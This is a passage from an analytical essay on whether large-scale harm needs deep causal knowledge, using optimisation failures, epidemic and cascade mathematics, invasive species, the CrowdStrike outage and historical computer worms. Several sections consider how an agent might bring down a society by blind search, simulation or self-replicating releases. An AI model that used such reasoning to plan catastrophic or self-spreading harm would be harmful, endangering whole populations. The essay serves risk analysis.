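A third search, for a lens system, found a design that performed twice as well as the best previously known ones, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues explain that experts often fail to account for such possibilities in a score because they are too ridiculous to think of. The organisers chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the stories do not show how often a search goes wrong. They do show that a design can score well despite almost any flaw the score does not measure.

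The same applies to the search for new medicines. A drug usually works by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and a computer can estimate how tightly a molecule will attach, which is called its binding score. A company that wants a headache pill could start with a molecule, make random changes to it, keep the versions with the best scores and repeat. The score doesn't measure what a molecule does to the stomach, so a molecule that causes bleeding ranks as high as one with the same score that doesn't.

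If the risk of bleeding is unrelated to binding, the top-scoring molecule will be about as risky as one picked at random. But the two may be related, for instance because molecules that attach tightly to one protein also tend to attach to others. Suppose scores and risks are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The best of 1,000 molecules will score about 3.2 standard deviations above average, so its expected risk is about 1.6 standard deviations above average, a level that about 5% of molecules exceed. With a million molecules, the top scorer's expected risk is about 2.4 standard deviations above average, which fewer than 1% exceed. Larger searches would therefore tend to find molecules that bind better but are riskier, even though risk plays no part in the selection. If the correlation were negative, the top scorer would tend to be safer than average.

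A chemist can subtract points for harms she knows about, and the search will then avoid them. But the foresight comes from her, and it covers only the harms she thought to include and could measure. For example, nobody designing a painkiller in 1970 would have subtracted points for Reye's syndrome.

A binding score is also only an estimate, and a search will tend to find the places where it is wrong. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who searched for a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms using a well-tested model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the model rated as excellent. After the physicists corrected the model, the search found another impossible arrangement. A molecule with a good binding score may similarly do nothing in a laboratory, so blind search with a quick, imperfect score still needs slower physical tests.

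Natural selection is a blind search that tests variants in the real world. When a germ multiplies, copying errors create variants, and those that leave more copies become more common. A variant that leaves 10% more copies than its rivals each generation will grow from one in a million to half the population in about 145 generations. A germ can become hard to treat this way without containing any model of medicine. Harm to patients affects the outcome only if it changes how well the germ spreads, so selection may make a germ milder in some conditions and more severe in others.

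### Why a catastrophe is hard to rehearse

All these searches could make many tries and lose little when one failed. Zalewski's fuzzer made hundreds of millions of tries in an afternoon. If each had taken a day, matching four bytes one at a time would have taken nearly three years, and guessing all four at once would have taken about 12 million years.

Nobody can try to bring down a society a thousand times and keep the best attempt, because there is only one world and it can't be restored between attempts. An attacker may also learn very little from partial success, as with the program that checks a whole password in one step.

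The earlier ten-step plan, in which each step has an even chance of working, shows how much it matters whether an agent can keep its partial successes. If it has to start again after any failure, it will need about a thousand attempts on average (2¹⁰). If it can repeat only the step that failed, it will need about 20 tries in total. Blind search is effective on the second kind of problem. Opponents who react turn it into the first kind by undoing earlier successes, and an agent with no model of them cannot predict when they will do so.

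An agent could instead rehearse in a simulation, but its plan would work in reality only if the simulation were accurate about how governments, firms and frightened people respond. Someone would have to build the rich causal model that step 1 requires, and the search would exploit any mistakes in it, as it did with the carbon atoms. Step 1 therefore still holds, although the knowledge is in the simulation instead of the agent. Steps 2 and 3 don't follow as easily, because a simulation might track what happens to hospitals while plans are scored only on whether the government has fallen. Nobody would then see the information about hospitals unless they looked for it.

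Parts of a plan are much easier to rehearse than the whole. An agent can test software on its own computers or a molecule in a laboratory as often as its resources allow. Blind search can therefore find a component, such as a flaw in a program. But somebody with a good causal model has to plan how to use that component, as with the intelligence agency and its hacking system, so step 1 still holds.

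The exception is a component that copies itself and keeps changing after its release. No one has to plan the rest of the campaign, because each new copy is another trial, and the harm from those trials falls on other people.

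## Harm that grows by replication or cascade

A dropped match can start a forest fire, but the trees supply almost all the heat, so the size of the fire depends on how much dry wood there is and hardly at all on what the person with the match knew about forests. The ten-step plan for bringing down a country takes skill because the agent has to carry out every step against resistance. Step 1 of the argument is much weaker if the agent only has to start the harm, which then spreads through its surroundings without further action.

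The harm from germs and rabbits grows by replication, because each germ or rabbit can produce more. A blackout grows by cascade, because each failure removes something that other parts of the system need. A supplier can also send the same fault to millions of customers, even if the fault cannot pass between customers.

### The arithmetic of copying

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases each case produces. Early in an outbreak, epidemiologists often model the spread as a branching process. *Heterogeneity matters* describes this process as a growing tree in which each case has a random number of "children".

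If R is below 1, each generation is smaller on average than the last, and one case leads to an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) cases in all, including itself. With R = 0.9 that is 10 cases, and with R = 0.99 it is 100. If R is above 1, the sum has no limit. With R = 2 and nothing to slow the growth, one case leads to 2³⁰ cases, just over a billion, in the thirtieth generation. If each generation takes five days, that takes 150 days. With R = 1.1, the thirtieth generation has only about 17 cases.

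A process with R above 1 can still die out if the first few cases happen to produce no others. Let q be the chance that the whole line descended from one case dies out. If that case produces m others, all m of their lines must die out too, which has probability qᵐ. Suppose m follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent chance events. Averaging over m then gives

q = exp(−R(1 − q))

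For R = 2 the solution is about 0.2, so a single case fails to start a large outbreak about 20% of the time.

The branching process has no limit on the number of hosts, so it cannot tell us how far a large outbreak will go. *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine* derives the final size by considering one person who could catch the disease. If the outbreak eventually infects a share z of the population, that person's total exposure over the whole outbreak is Rz, and the chance of escaping infection is exp(−Rz). The share who escape is also 1 − z, so

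z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

For R = 2, substituting z = 0.8 into the right side gives 1 − exp(−1.6), which is also about 0.8, so the outbreak reaches about 80% of those exposed to it. For R = 1.1, it reaches about 18%.

| R | Chance that one case fails to start a large outbreak | Share infected in a large outbreak | Share that must be immune to prevent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | practically none | none |
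| 1.1 | 82% | 18% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | 94% | 67% |

The outcome is very sensitive to R when R is near 1. In a population of a billion, one case leads to about ten in all if R is 0.9, but if R is 1.1 and the outbreak takes hold, it infects about 176 million people. Someone who ran a small trial and estimated R as 1, give or take 0.1, would not know which outcome to expect.

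Many processes also vary more than the Poisson distribution implies. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimates that about 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of the transmission early in the Covid-19 pandemic. If R is 2.5 and transmission is that uneven, a single case fails to start a large outbreak about 86% of the time, compared with 11% under the Poisson distribution. But five separate cases have a 53% chance of starting one, and twenty have a 95% chance. A person who brought in one case and saw no large outbreak would learn little about whether the next case would start one.

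### How far it spreads and how much it damages

The final-size equation does not include the harm done by each case. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* makes this point about an epidemic model that includes hospital and intensive care. The rates at which patients need those services affect the burden on hospitals but not how many people catch the disease. If N is the number of possible hosts and h is the average harm per case, the total harm is roughly N × z × h, and R determines only z.

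Suppose a woman buys a water plant for her pond and has two by the end of the summer. She has learned that R is above 1 in her pond, which is all she needs to know to grow the plant. If a duck carries a piece of it to a river, the damage will depend on how many miles of slow water lie downstream, which fish need the light that the plant blocks, and who makes a living from those fish. With R = 2, the plant might end up in 80 of the 100 ponds in an isolated valley or in 800,000 of a million ponds across a continent, and she couldn't predict which from what she saw in her own pond.

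Her observation may not even hold in the river, because R depends on the surroundings as well as on what is spreading. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* describes how Australian researchers released a virus in the 1930s to control rabbits and found that it hardly spread. They had tried it in very dry country without mosquitoes, which carry the virus from rabbit to rabbit. Later researchers tried wetter areas, and from December 1950 the virus spread across much of south-eastern Australia in a single summer. An agent that relied on the early trials would have badly underestimated how far the virus could spread.

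### Rabbits, moths and toads

The rabbits came from an earlier release. Thomas Austin, an English settler, wanted rabbits to hunt on his estate in Victoria, and his family in Somerset sent him some in 1859. The University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* quotes his great-niece's recollection that the family found six young wild rabbits and bought seven that villagers had kept in hutches. They apparently bred on or before the 80-day voyage, since 24 arrived on Christmas Day.

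*A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) compared genetic data from 187 rabbits and traced nearly all the mainland Australian rabbits in the sample to a single shipment. The rabbits spread at about 100 km a year, and within 50 years they occupied an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal. They still cost Australian farmers about A$200 million a year, and *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release with pindone* reports that they affect 322 threatened species.

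Austin knew that rabbits breed, and he wanted them to. In 1865 he told a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his estate, and presented this as proof of the "extraordinary fecundity of the English rabbit". To foresee the damage, he would have needed to know about grass, soil, predators and farms thousands of kilometres away.

The evidence available to Austin was also misleading. Settlers had imported rabbits to the mainland more than 90 times before 1859, and had released them into the wild on at least about 27 of those occasions, without starting an invasion. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because even if each release had a one-in-ten chance of starting an invasion, there was about a 6% chance that all 27 would fail. The earlier rabbits were also mostly domestic, and Alves and colleagues argue that the wild ancestry of Austin's rabbits made them better suited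 to the country. They accept that new pasture and the killing of predators helped, but point out that if these changes had been enough, several local populations would have spread.

However, someone who knew more history could have foreseen a serious risk. Alves and colleagues mention that Balearic Islanders once asked the Roman emperor for help against rabbits, and that in the fifteenth century the offspring of one pregnant rabbit drove settlers off the island of Porto Santo. This supports Pinker's side, because a widely read general agent would probably know such stories even if it knew little about Australian soil.

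The spongy moth's escape shows that foresight can come too late. Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, a French artist and amateur entomologist, brought the moth to Medford, Massachusetts, in the late 1860s, probably for experiments in breeding silk-producing insects. Some escaped. The usual account is that he understood the danger and told other entomologists, but nobody acted. By about 1890 caterpillars were stripping the trees of whole neighbourhoods, and the state began trying to eradicate the moth, but gave up ten years later. Trouvelot knew far more about his insects than Austin did about ecology, but he could not use that knowledge to reverse the escape once it had happened.

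Scientists, the sugar industry and the government supported bringing the cane toad to Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles whose grubs attack the roots of sugar cane. Live Science's *Everyone Agreed*, by Nigel Turvey, points out that the plan required toads on the ground to catch flying adult beetles. Supporters had seen a moth introduced in 1926 succeed against the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and the toad had already been used on sugar plantations elsewhere. They did not understand that native animals would die from eating the poisonous toads. The first survey of the damage appeared 40 years after the release.

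Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown, in *A famous failure*, found that sugar production did not rise significantly after the toads' release, possibly because the toads also ate native predators of the beetles. The introducers therefore poorly predicted the toads' effect on sugar production as well as the side effects. Pinker compares what an agent can do with what it can foresee, but the introducers caused the toads' spread without being good at controlling pests. They only had to transport some toads and keep them alive.

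Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, publicly warned that the cane toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit or the prickly pear. Other scientists called his fears "decidedly pessimistic". He was right about the risk, and his comparison did not depend on knowing that toads would poison the animals that ate them. So a crude model may be enough to foresee harm from releasing something that breeds, but others have to take the warning seriously for it to prevent that harm.

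### Failures that pass through a network

A cascade can do great damage even when nothing makes copies of itself. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives each member of a network a threshold, the share of its neighbours that must change state before it does. The change could be buying a new product or breaking down.

For example, suppose every bank fails once a fifth of the banks it deals with have failed. One failure can bring down a bank that deals with five others or fewer, but not a bank that deals with six or more. Watts calls the banks that one failure can bring down vulnerable, and argues that one failure can spread through the whole system only if enough vulnerable banks are connected to one another. If the links are random, his formula gives the condition

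z × P(a bank has at most 3 links) > 1

where z is now the average number of links and the number of links follows a Poisson distribution. This holds when z is between about 1 and 5.8. With fewer links, the system is in pieces that cannot pass failures to one another. With more, most banks have so many partners that the loss of one does not bring them down. Watts simulated networks of 10,000 members and found that the range in which large cascades occurred was close to the one his formula predicted.

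Near the upper limit, a failure usually spreads very little, but occasionally one spreads through nearly the entire network. Beforehand, it may look the same as failures that stayed small. A bank manager could cause such a cascade without unusual skill, and her experience of harmless failures would reassure her beforehand. Deliberately starting one is harder. Watts found that in sparse networks the best-connected members are much more likely than average to start a large cascade, but in dense networks they are not. An attacker would need to know which members are vulnerable and how they are connected, as step 1 implies.

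Networks that depend on each other can collapse more suddenly than a single network. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models a network of power stations and a network of computers, in which each station powers one computer and that computer controls the station. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. A failed station therefore shuts down its computer, which may cut off other computers, whose stations then shut down, and so on.

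If the links in each network are random and each member has four on average, a single network keeps a large connected core until about 75% of its members have failed. The paired networks collapse completely after about 39% of the members of one have failed. When the initial failure is just below that level, about 31% of the system still works. A slightly larger failure leaves practically nothing working.

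Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, attribute Italy's nationwide blackout of 28 September 2003 to this kind of dependence. In their simulation based on a map of the Italian networks, the failure of one power station led to a blackout across more than half the system. They add that if most computers have emergency power and so do not depend on the stations, the system declines gradually instead of collapsing. The model's links are random, so its figures are not estimates for real power grids. But it shows that the same initial damage can have very different results in two systems, depending on a feature that the person who caused the damage may never have seen.

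### A fault sent to millions of computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file that told its software which suspicious behaviour to look for on Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), this was a regular update to collect information about possible new methods of attack. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, which also says that the crashes seriously disrupted hospitals and airlines.

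According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file's format had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had accepted anything in the last field, so the software had never needed to read the missing value. The new file required a specific value there, so the software tried to read past the end of the list, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking program missed the problem because it was also written to expect 21 values.

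R was zero in this case, since a crashed computer did not crash any others. The failure was large because many computers took updates from the same company at the same time. If a fault had spread by copying itself from one computer, the number of affected computers would have had to double about every three and a half minutes to reach 8.5 million in 78 minutes.

CrowdStrike also had the opposite kind of ignorance from Austin's. The company knew that its software ran on many important computers and started early each time they booted, but it did not know that this particular file would crash them. It could still have limited the damage by sending the file to a few computers first. If it had started with 1% of those affected, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. It has since begun releasing such files in stages. An agent that cannot foresee a specific accident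 may still foresee that some accident is possible and test on a small scale first.

The damage was also repairable. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers running the software were back online. Recovery might have been much harder if the fault had destroyed data or also crashed the computers needed for repairs.

### What stops the growth

A process that spreads from host to host slows down as it uses up its hosts. If each case initially infects two others on average (R = 2), that number falls below one once more than half the population is immune. The outbreak still infects about 80% of the population, because people already infected at that point keep infecting others. A rabbit population is likewise limited by the supply of grass and eventually by the coast.

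People can also slow an epidemic by changing their behaviour. In one simulation in *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics*, such changes reduce the effective reproduction number from 1.8 to about 1.4. By the final-size equation, this cuts the share infected from about 73% to 52%. Many people must change their behaviour to affect the average this much. If defenders take 60 days to notice a problem and act, one that doubles every 30 days will have grown fourfold, while one that doubles every five days will have grown about four thousandfold.

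A response may not last, either. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that the virus released in 1950 reduced the number of pest rabbits by more than 90%. But within two years, milder forms of the virus had appeared and rabbits were evolving resistance.

Most introductions never need a response. The 90 importations before Austin's are one example, and New Zealand had a similar history. *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* says that domestic rabbits there did not spread far, while wild ones later followed the sheep pastures inland "with astonishing speed". One person releasing an unfamiliar species will usually cause no serious harm, but that doesn't mean thousands of people could do the same without any of them causing it.

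### Reaching civilization scale

To threaten a whole society, a process would have to keep R above 1 in many places, so that it did not run out of hosts early or stop at a border. It would have to grow faster than people could find and apply a remedy. It would also have to damage things that society cannot do without faster than they could be repaired. The rabbits met the first condition across a continent, but they took decades to spread, and the country kept functioning despite the damage to farms and wildlife. The CrowdStrike failure was extremely fast, but it affected a small share of computers and was mostly over within ten days.

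Replication and cascade could also combine. Suppose that something spreads between power stations and disables each one it reaches. Suppose also that each station depends on a control computer, as in the model of paired networks, and that stations and computers have four links each on average. With R = 1.2, a full outbreak would disable about 31% of the stations, and about half of the system would still work. With R = 1.3, it would disable about 42%, and the whole system would collapse. This assumes that the outbreak hits stations at random and that nobody repairs them in the meantime. A person who started the outbreak would do the same thing in either case, and could predict the outcome only by knowing R very accurately and understanding the links between the networks.

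The arrival of European diseases in the Americas is an extreme historical case. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, when nobody knew what a virus was, and the people who carried it across the ocean did not need to understand it to spread it. Few people in the region had any immunity, and so many fell ill at once that there was often nobody to bring them food and water. Historians disagree about the numbers, but many estimate that epidemics, together with war and forced labour, killed well over half the population within a century. Disease did much of the damage, though conquest also helped bring down the Aztec state.

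Step 1 is therefore false as a general claim about harm on this scale. An agent trying to cause such a catastrophe would have to check that all the conditions held, which would take much of the knowledge that step 1 requires. An accident can happen whenever the conditions hold, whether or not anyone knows about them. Such accidents are rare because the conditions seldom hold together, not because the people involved know enough to avoid them.

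The carriers of 1520 also lacked knowledge that schools now teach. An agent with that knowledge can see, without calculating R or mapping a network, that releasing something self-replicating where it is new carries a serious risk. Writers of self-spreading computer programs have the same reason for caution. That knowledge helps much less when an agent does not realise its product can spread, as when a supplier sends out what it believes is a routine file.

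## Computer worms that spread further than their authors intended

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. Worms are the best-documented test of step 2, the claim that the knowledge an agent uses to get its result also covers the side effects. A worm's author has to know how to break into a particular kind of software, or borrow the method from someone who does. Once the worm is released, engineers can read its code and work out what its author tried to do and to avoid. In a few cases a court or an official inquiry has also examined what the author expected.

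### The Morris worm (1988)

In the autumn of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year computer science graduate student at Cornell University. He had found security flaws in machines on the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, mainly for researchers. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, he wrote a worm to demonstrate how poor the network's security was. He wanted it to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed.

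Morris understood the main danger, which was that several copies on one computer would slow it down and eventually crash it. He designed the worm to skip computers that already had a copy, but he expected programmers to defeat this check by making their computers falsely report having one. He therefore made the worm install another copy anyway every seventh time a computer reported having a copy. He also relied on people shutting down their computers, which removed the worm and typically happened every week or two.

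Robert Morris released his worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide its connection with Cornell. It copied itself far faster than he had expected, and many machines crashed or froze. According to the court, he underestimated how often copies would try the same computer.

A simple calculation shows why the exception was so dangerous. Suppose the worm has reached every computer it can infect, each copy lasts a week, and each copy tries seven other computers an hour. One try in seven adds a copy, so each copy produces one more every hour, and the number of copies doubles about every 40 minutes until the machines are too slow to run them. A rule of one in seventy would have lengthened the doubling time only to about seven hours. Each copy makes 1,176 tries in a week, so the exception would have had to be rarer than one in 1,176 for each copy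 to produce fewer than one other on average. Seven tries an hour is an illustrative rate, but under a one-in-seven rule, copies that last a week multiply whenever each makes more than one try a day.

The check was also faulty. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), whose team at MIT took the worm apart, found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that the check often failed when several copies started within seconds of each other or when the computer was slow. When it failed, the copy kept running. Extra copies slowed the computer, which made further failures more likely. Even a copy that was due to quit did a lot of work first.

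Eichin and Rochlis point out that the overload also ruined the worm, because it led people to notice the worm and fight back. Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed, so he would have had to predict this side effect to succeed, which gives Pinker some support. An author who wanted only to reach as many computers as possible would not have needed to predict it.

Testing did not prevent the mistake either. Cornell's mail logs show that from 19 October someone, presumably Morris, was testing one of the worm's ways into other computers. Such tests can show whether a copy gets in, but not how often thousands of copies will encounter one another.

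When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted Andrew Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning with instructions at about half past three in the morning. By then many sites had shut off their mail to keep the worm out, and the computer that should have relayed the warning was off the network for most of the crisis. One of MIT's systems received it on Saturday, two days later. Meanwhile, programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere had worked out their own remedies. The first came less than 12 hours after the worm's discovery, according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991), and most sites were clear by Friday evening. Morris understood the problem better than almost anyone but, like Trouvelot with his moths, could do very little about it once it had escaped.

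Nobody counted the computers that the worm infected. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, traces the common figure of 6,000 to press accounts. These reportedly took an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT and applied that share to the whole internet. The auditors object that other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. His lower figure looks too low, because Eichin and Rochlis relay a report from Stanford that the worm had reached most of the Unix machines on campus, which apparently numbered about 2,500. If that was accurate, Stanford alone had more than 1,000 infected machines.

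The cost is just as uncertain. The same Harvard researcher estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million, although two government laboratories alone reported a combined $172,500 in losses, nearly all of it staff time. Some in the industry claimed about $96 million. A Cornell commission disputed this, partly because nobody had permanently lost any work. But the experts GAO consulted thought a slightly altered worm could have erased files, or changed them for weeks without anyone noticing.

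Morris's state of mind is harder to establish than his mistake. The Second Circuit did not have to decide whether he meant to do damage, because it held that the law required only an intent to access the computers without permission. He was sentenced to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The Cornell commission had to guess at his motives because he declined to speak to it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*, the commission rejected the idea that he had wanted to expose poor security and suggested that he might have had no clear purpose.

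The commission concluded that Morris probably did not want to clog the computers, but clearly should have known the worm would multiply uncontrollably. It also accused him of "reckless disregard", although "should have known" describes negligence under the Model Penal Code. His precautions show that he knew extra copies were dangerous, which points to recklessness. But if he honestly believed the precautions had dealt with the danger, negligence is the better description.

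### SQL Slammer (2003)

Morris had at least a few hours to notice his mistake, but the people who wrote Slammer would have had only minutes. The worm appeared on 25 January 2003 and used a flaw in Microsoft database software. Microsoft had released a fix the previous July, but many customers had not installed it. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) measured the worm's growth from traffic arriving at several networks, including an unused one where hardly any traffic was legitimate. At first the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds.

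Slammer, a 2003 worm, at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, a rate at which one copy becomes 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled every 37 minutes, would have needed about ten hours. Slammer slowed after about three minutes because its copies were filling the connections they needed to spread, but it still infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues recorded almost 75,000 infected addresses and believe the true number was higher. Many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every computer it could.

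Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything. All the harm came from the volume of traffic and from the database computers that stopped working.

- Many Bank of America customers could not use its 13,000 cash machines, as ATM Marketplace's *BofA ATMs impacted by computer worm* (2003) reported.
- Outside Seattle, an emergency call centre serving two police departments and at least 14 fire departments had to work with pencil and paper for hours, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003).
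- Effects were worse overseas, with major problems in South Korea and Japan, and Finland's telephone system suffered too, according to the Taipei Times (2003).

Moore and colleagues also list cancelled flights and interference with elections, and they call all these consequences unforeseen. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by the same team, describes the amount of disruption as surprising. Some of these leading worm experts had predicted before 2003 that a worm could spread this fast, but they had not foreseen who would lose service.

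The worm also got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2003), told plant operators that a computer display of the plant's safety readings was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The reactor was not running, and the NRC said in a press release that the affected systems do not control its safe operation. The worm reportedly came in over a line that bypassed the plant's firewall and had been left in place because nobody had told the plant's computer engineers about the danger. The worm's authors could hardly have known about a weakness that the plant's own engineers had missed, but they could have known that some of the computers running a popular database would be in important places.

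Slammer was the fastest worm anyone had seen, but whoever wrote it had not fully mastered their own program. The program was only 376 bytes long, about as many characters as a short paragraph. Moore and colleagues found two mistakes in the code for choosing which addresses to try, which limited any one copy to part of the internet. The worm succeeded anyway because different copies covered different parts.

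Nobody has publicly identified the worm's authors, so we can't tell whether they expected the outages. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. The authors may have left out this ability because they did not want to destroy anything, or because they never thought about what would happen after the worm reached a machine.

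### Welchia (2003)

In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected hundreds of thousands of Windows computers. A week after it appeared, somebody released Welchia, also known as Nachi, a worm intended to help. It got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Its author also set it to delete itself at the start of 2004.

Each copy of Welchia then looked for more computers to fix. One copy's searches would have been harmless, but thousands of copies inside an organisation overwhelmed its network. Welchia disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps's internal network and Air Canada's check-in desks, and in September it helped shut down the State Department's visa-checking system for several hours.

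Welchia's author understood the flaw, the repair and the harm Blaster was doing, and seems to have overlooked only the total traffic Welchia would generate. But Slammer had made traffic the most famous problem with worms that January, and anyone who followed computer security closely enough to write Welchia would almost certainly have heard about it. So this looks like a failure at step 3. The author probably knew that worm traffic could do harm but did not apply that knowledge to a program meant to help.

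### Stuxnet (2010)

The people who wrote Stuxnet knew a great deal about their target. Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010 and found that it was designed to damage uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. No government has admitted writing it, but the New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had created it together. Outside analysts estimate that it may have destroyed about a thousand centrifuges.

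By the end of September 2010, Stuxnet had reached about 100,000 computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, according to the security company Symantec. Almost none of them were damaged, because the worm interfered only with industrial equipment that matched a detailed description of the target plant. Its authors had also limited how many computers an infected memory stick could pass it to, and had set a date in 2012 after which it would stop spreading. They could cause the harm in one place and avoid it almost everywhere else, which is good evidence, by the test drawn from the theorems on world models, that they had modelled that harm.

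It is less clear whether they foresaw the spread. According to the New York Times, a programming error let the worm escape from the plant on an engineer's computer, and the discovery dismayed officials in Washington. Symantec's evidence suggests instead that the authors released the worm outside the plant and let it spread until someone carried it in. Each copy kept a record of the computers it had passed through, and the company traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran. On this reading, the authors used the wide spread to reach an isolated network and accepted the risk that someone would find the worm. The escape did their victims little harm, but it exposed the operation and let anyone study the weapon.

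### WannaCry and NotPetya (2017)

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of intrusion tools, reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency, and two worms soon used them. The worms' makers had borrowed the most difficult part of the work, so they needed even less causal knowledge of their own than Morris did.

WannaCry appeared on 12 May, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British government estimated that the attack cost the service £92 million. The makers collected only about $140,000, partly because victims soon learned that paying was unlikely to recover their files.

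The makers had also programmed each copy of the worm to try to contact a certain web address and go no further if it got an answer. On the first day, a British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address, mainly to study the infections, and found that he had halted most of the spread. Nobody outside the group knows why the makers included this check. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea, which denied it, and in 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok.

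WannaCry's makers intended to lock files to get a ransom, but the cancelled appointments were a side effect. A gang that wanted money would have done better with a worm that spread more slowly, attracted less attention from governments and kept track of who had paid. WannaCry was poorly suited to its apparent purpose, so it is difficult to infer anything about what its makers expected.

NotPetya first spread on 27 June 2017 through an update to accounting software that firms use to file taxes in Ukraine. It then moved through the internal networks of companies with offices there. It disabled the Danish shipping line Maersk's computers around the world, along with those of the American drug company Merck and a European subsidiary of the delivery firm FedEx. White House officials estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. In 2018 the United States and Britain attributed the attack to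 the Russian military, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to the indictment, three victims, including a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost nearly $1 billion between them. Russia has denied responsibility.

There is good evidence that the makers did not much care how far the damage went. NotPetya demanded a ransom, but its purpose was destruction. The code it showed each victim was random, so the makers could not have unlocked the files of anyone who paid. They had also had access to the accounting software for weeks, and the security company ESET found that their earlier, hidden additions to it collected the official registration number of each organisation using it. They could therefore have found out which foreign firms they were about to hit. NotPetya had no equivalent of Stuxnet's test for the right target,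 and it damaged Russian companies too, including the state oil firm Rosneft. The prosecutors say that the same unit attacked the computers of the 2018 Winter Olympics eight months after NotPetya, which people horrified by the damage they had caused would probably not have done.

NotPetya looked for new machines inside the networks it had already entered, instead of across the whole internet as Slammer had. Its makers may have been trying to keep the damage in Ukraine, without realising that a shipping company's office in Odesa shares a network with its headquarters in Copenhagen. They may also have chosen this method just because it worked best against companies. Or they may have wanted to frighten foreign firms away from Ukraine, in which case the foreign damage was part of the goal. It seems most likely that they were indifferent to damage abroad, though the public evidence doesn't settle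 it.

### Shai-Hulud (2025)

Programmers build much of their software from packages of code that other people have written and shared. In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. When it reached a package publisher's computer, it stole the publisher's passwords and keys and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages. It infected more than 500 packages before npm's owner, GitHub, removed them. A second version in November infected hundreds more.

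Whoever wrote the worm understood that programmers trust one another's packages and that a single publisher may be responsible for dozens. The worm could not have spread without this knowledge of people as well as machines. But its author did not need to know who used the packages, which might have ended up in a game or in a bank's software.

The worm also put much of what it stole on public web pages, where other criminals could take it. The November version tried to erase the user's files when it could not steal anything or spread further. These were deliberate choices, and anyone able to write the worm would have understood their effect on the victims. The eventual harm to the victims' customers is unknown, probably even to the author.

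### Misjudged, accepted or unknown

| Worm | Reach | How the wider harm came about | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | Perhaps 1,000 to 6,000 computers | Misjudged | Step 2, on the size of the danger |
| Welchia | No reliable count | Misjudged | Probably step 3 |
| Stuxnet | About 100,000 computers | Spread probably accepted, damage limited | None for the damage |
| NotPetya | Companies in dozens of countries | Probably foreseen but accepted | Step 4 |
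| Shai-Hulud | More than 500 packages in its first wave | Foreseen but accepted | Step 4, and step 2 for users further along |
| Slammer | At least 75,000 computers | Unknown | Step 2, 3 or 4 |
| WannaCry | More than 200,000 computers | Unknown | Step 2, 3 or 4 |

Only two of the seven are reasonably clear cases of people who tried to avoid the harm and failed. In both, the author knew, or easily could have known, what could go wrong with a worm but misjudged how much. Morris knew that copies could pile up but misjudged the rate. Welchia's author must have known that searching for computers uses the network, but did not work out the total traffic. No one in these cases was as ignorant as Austin was of Australian grassland.

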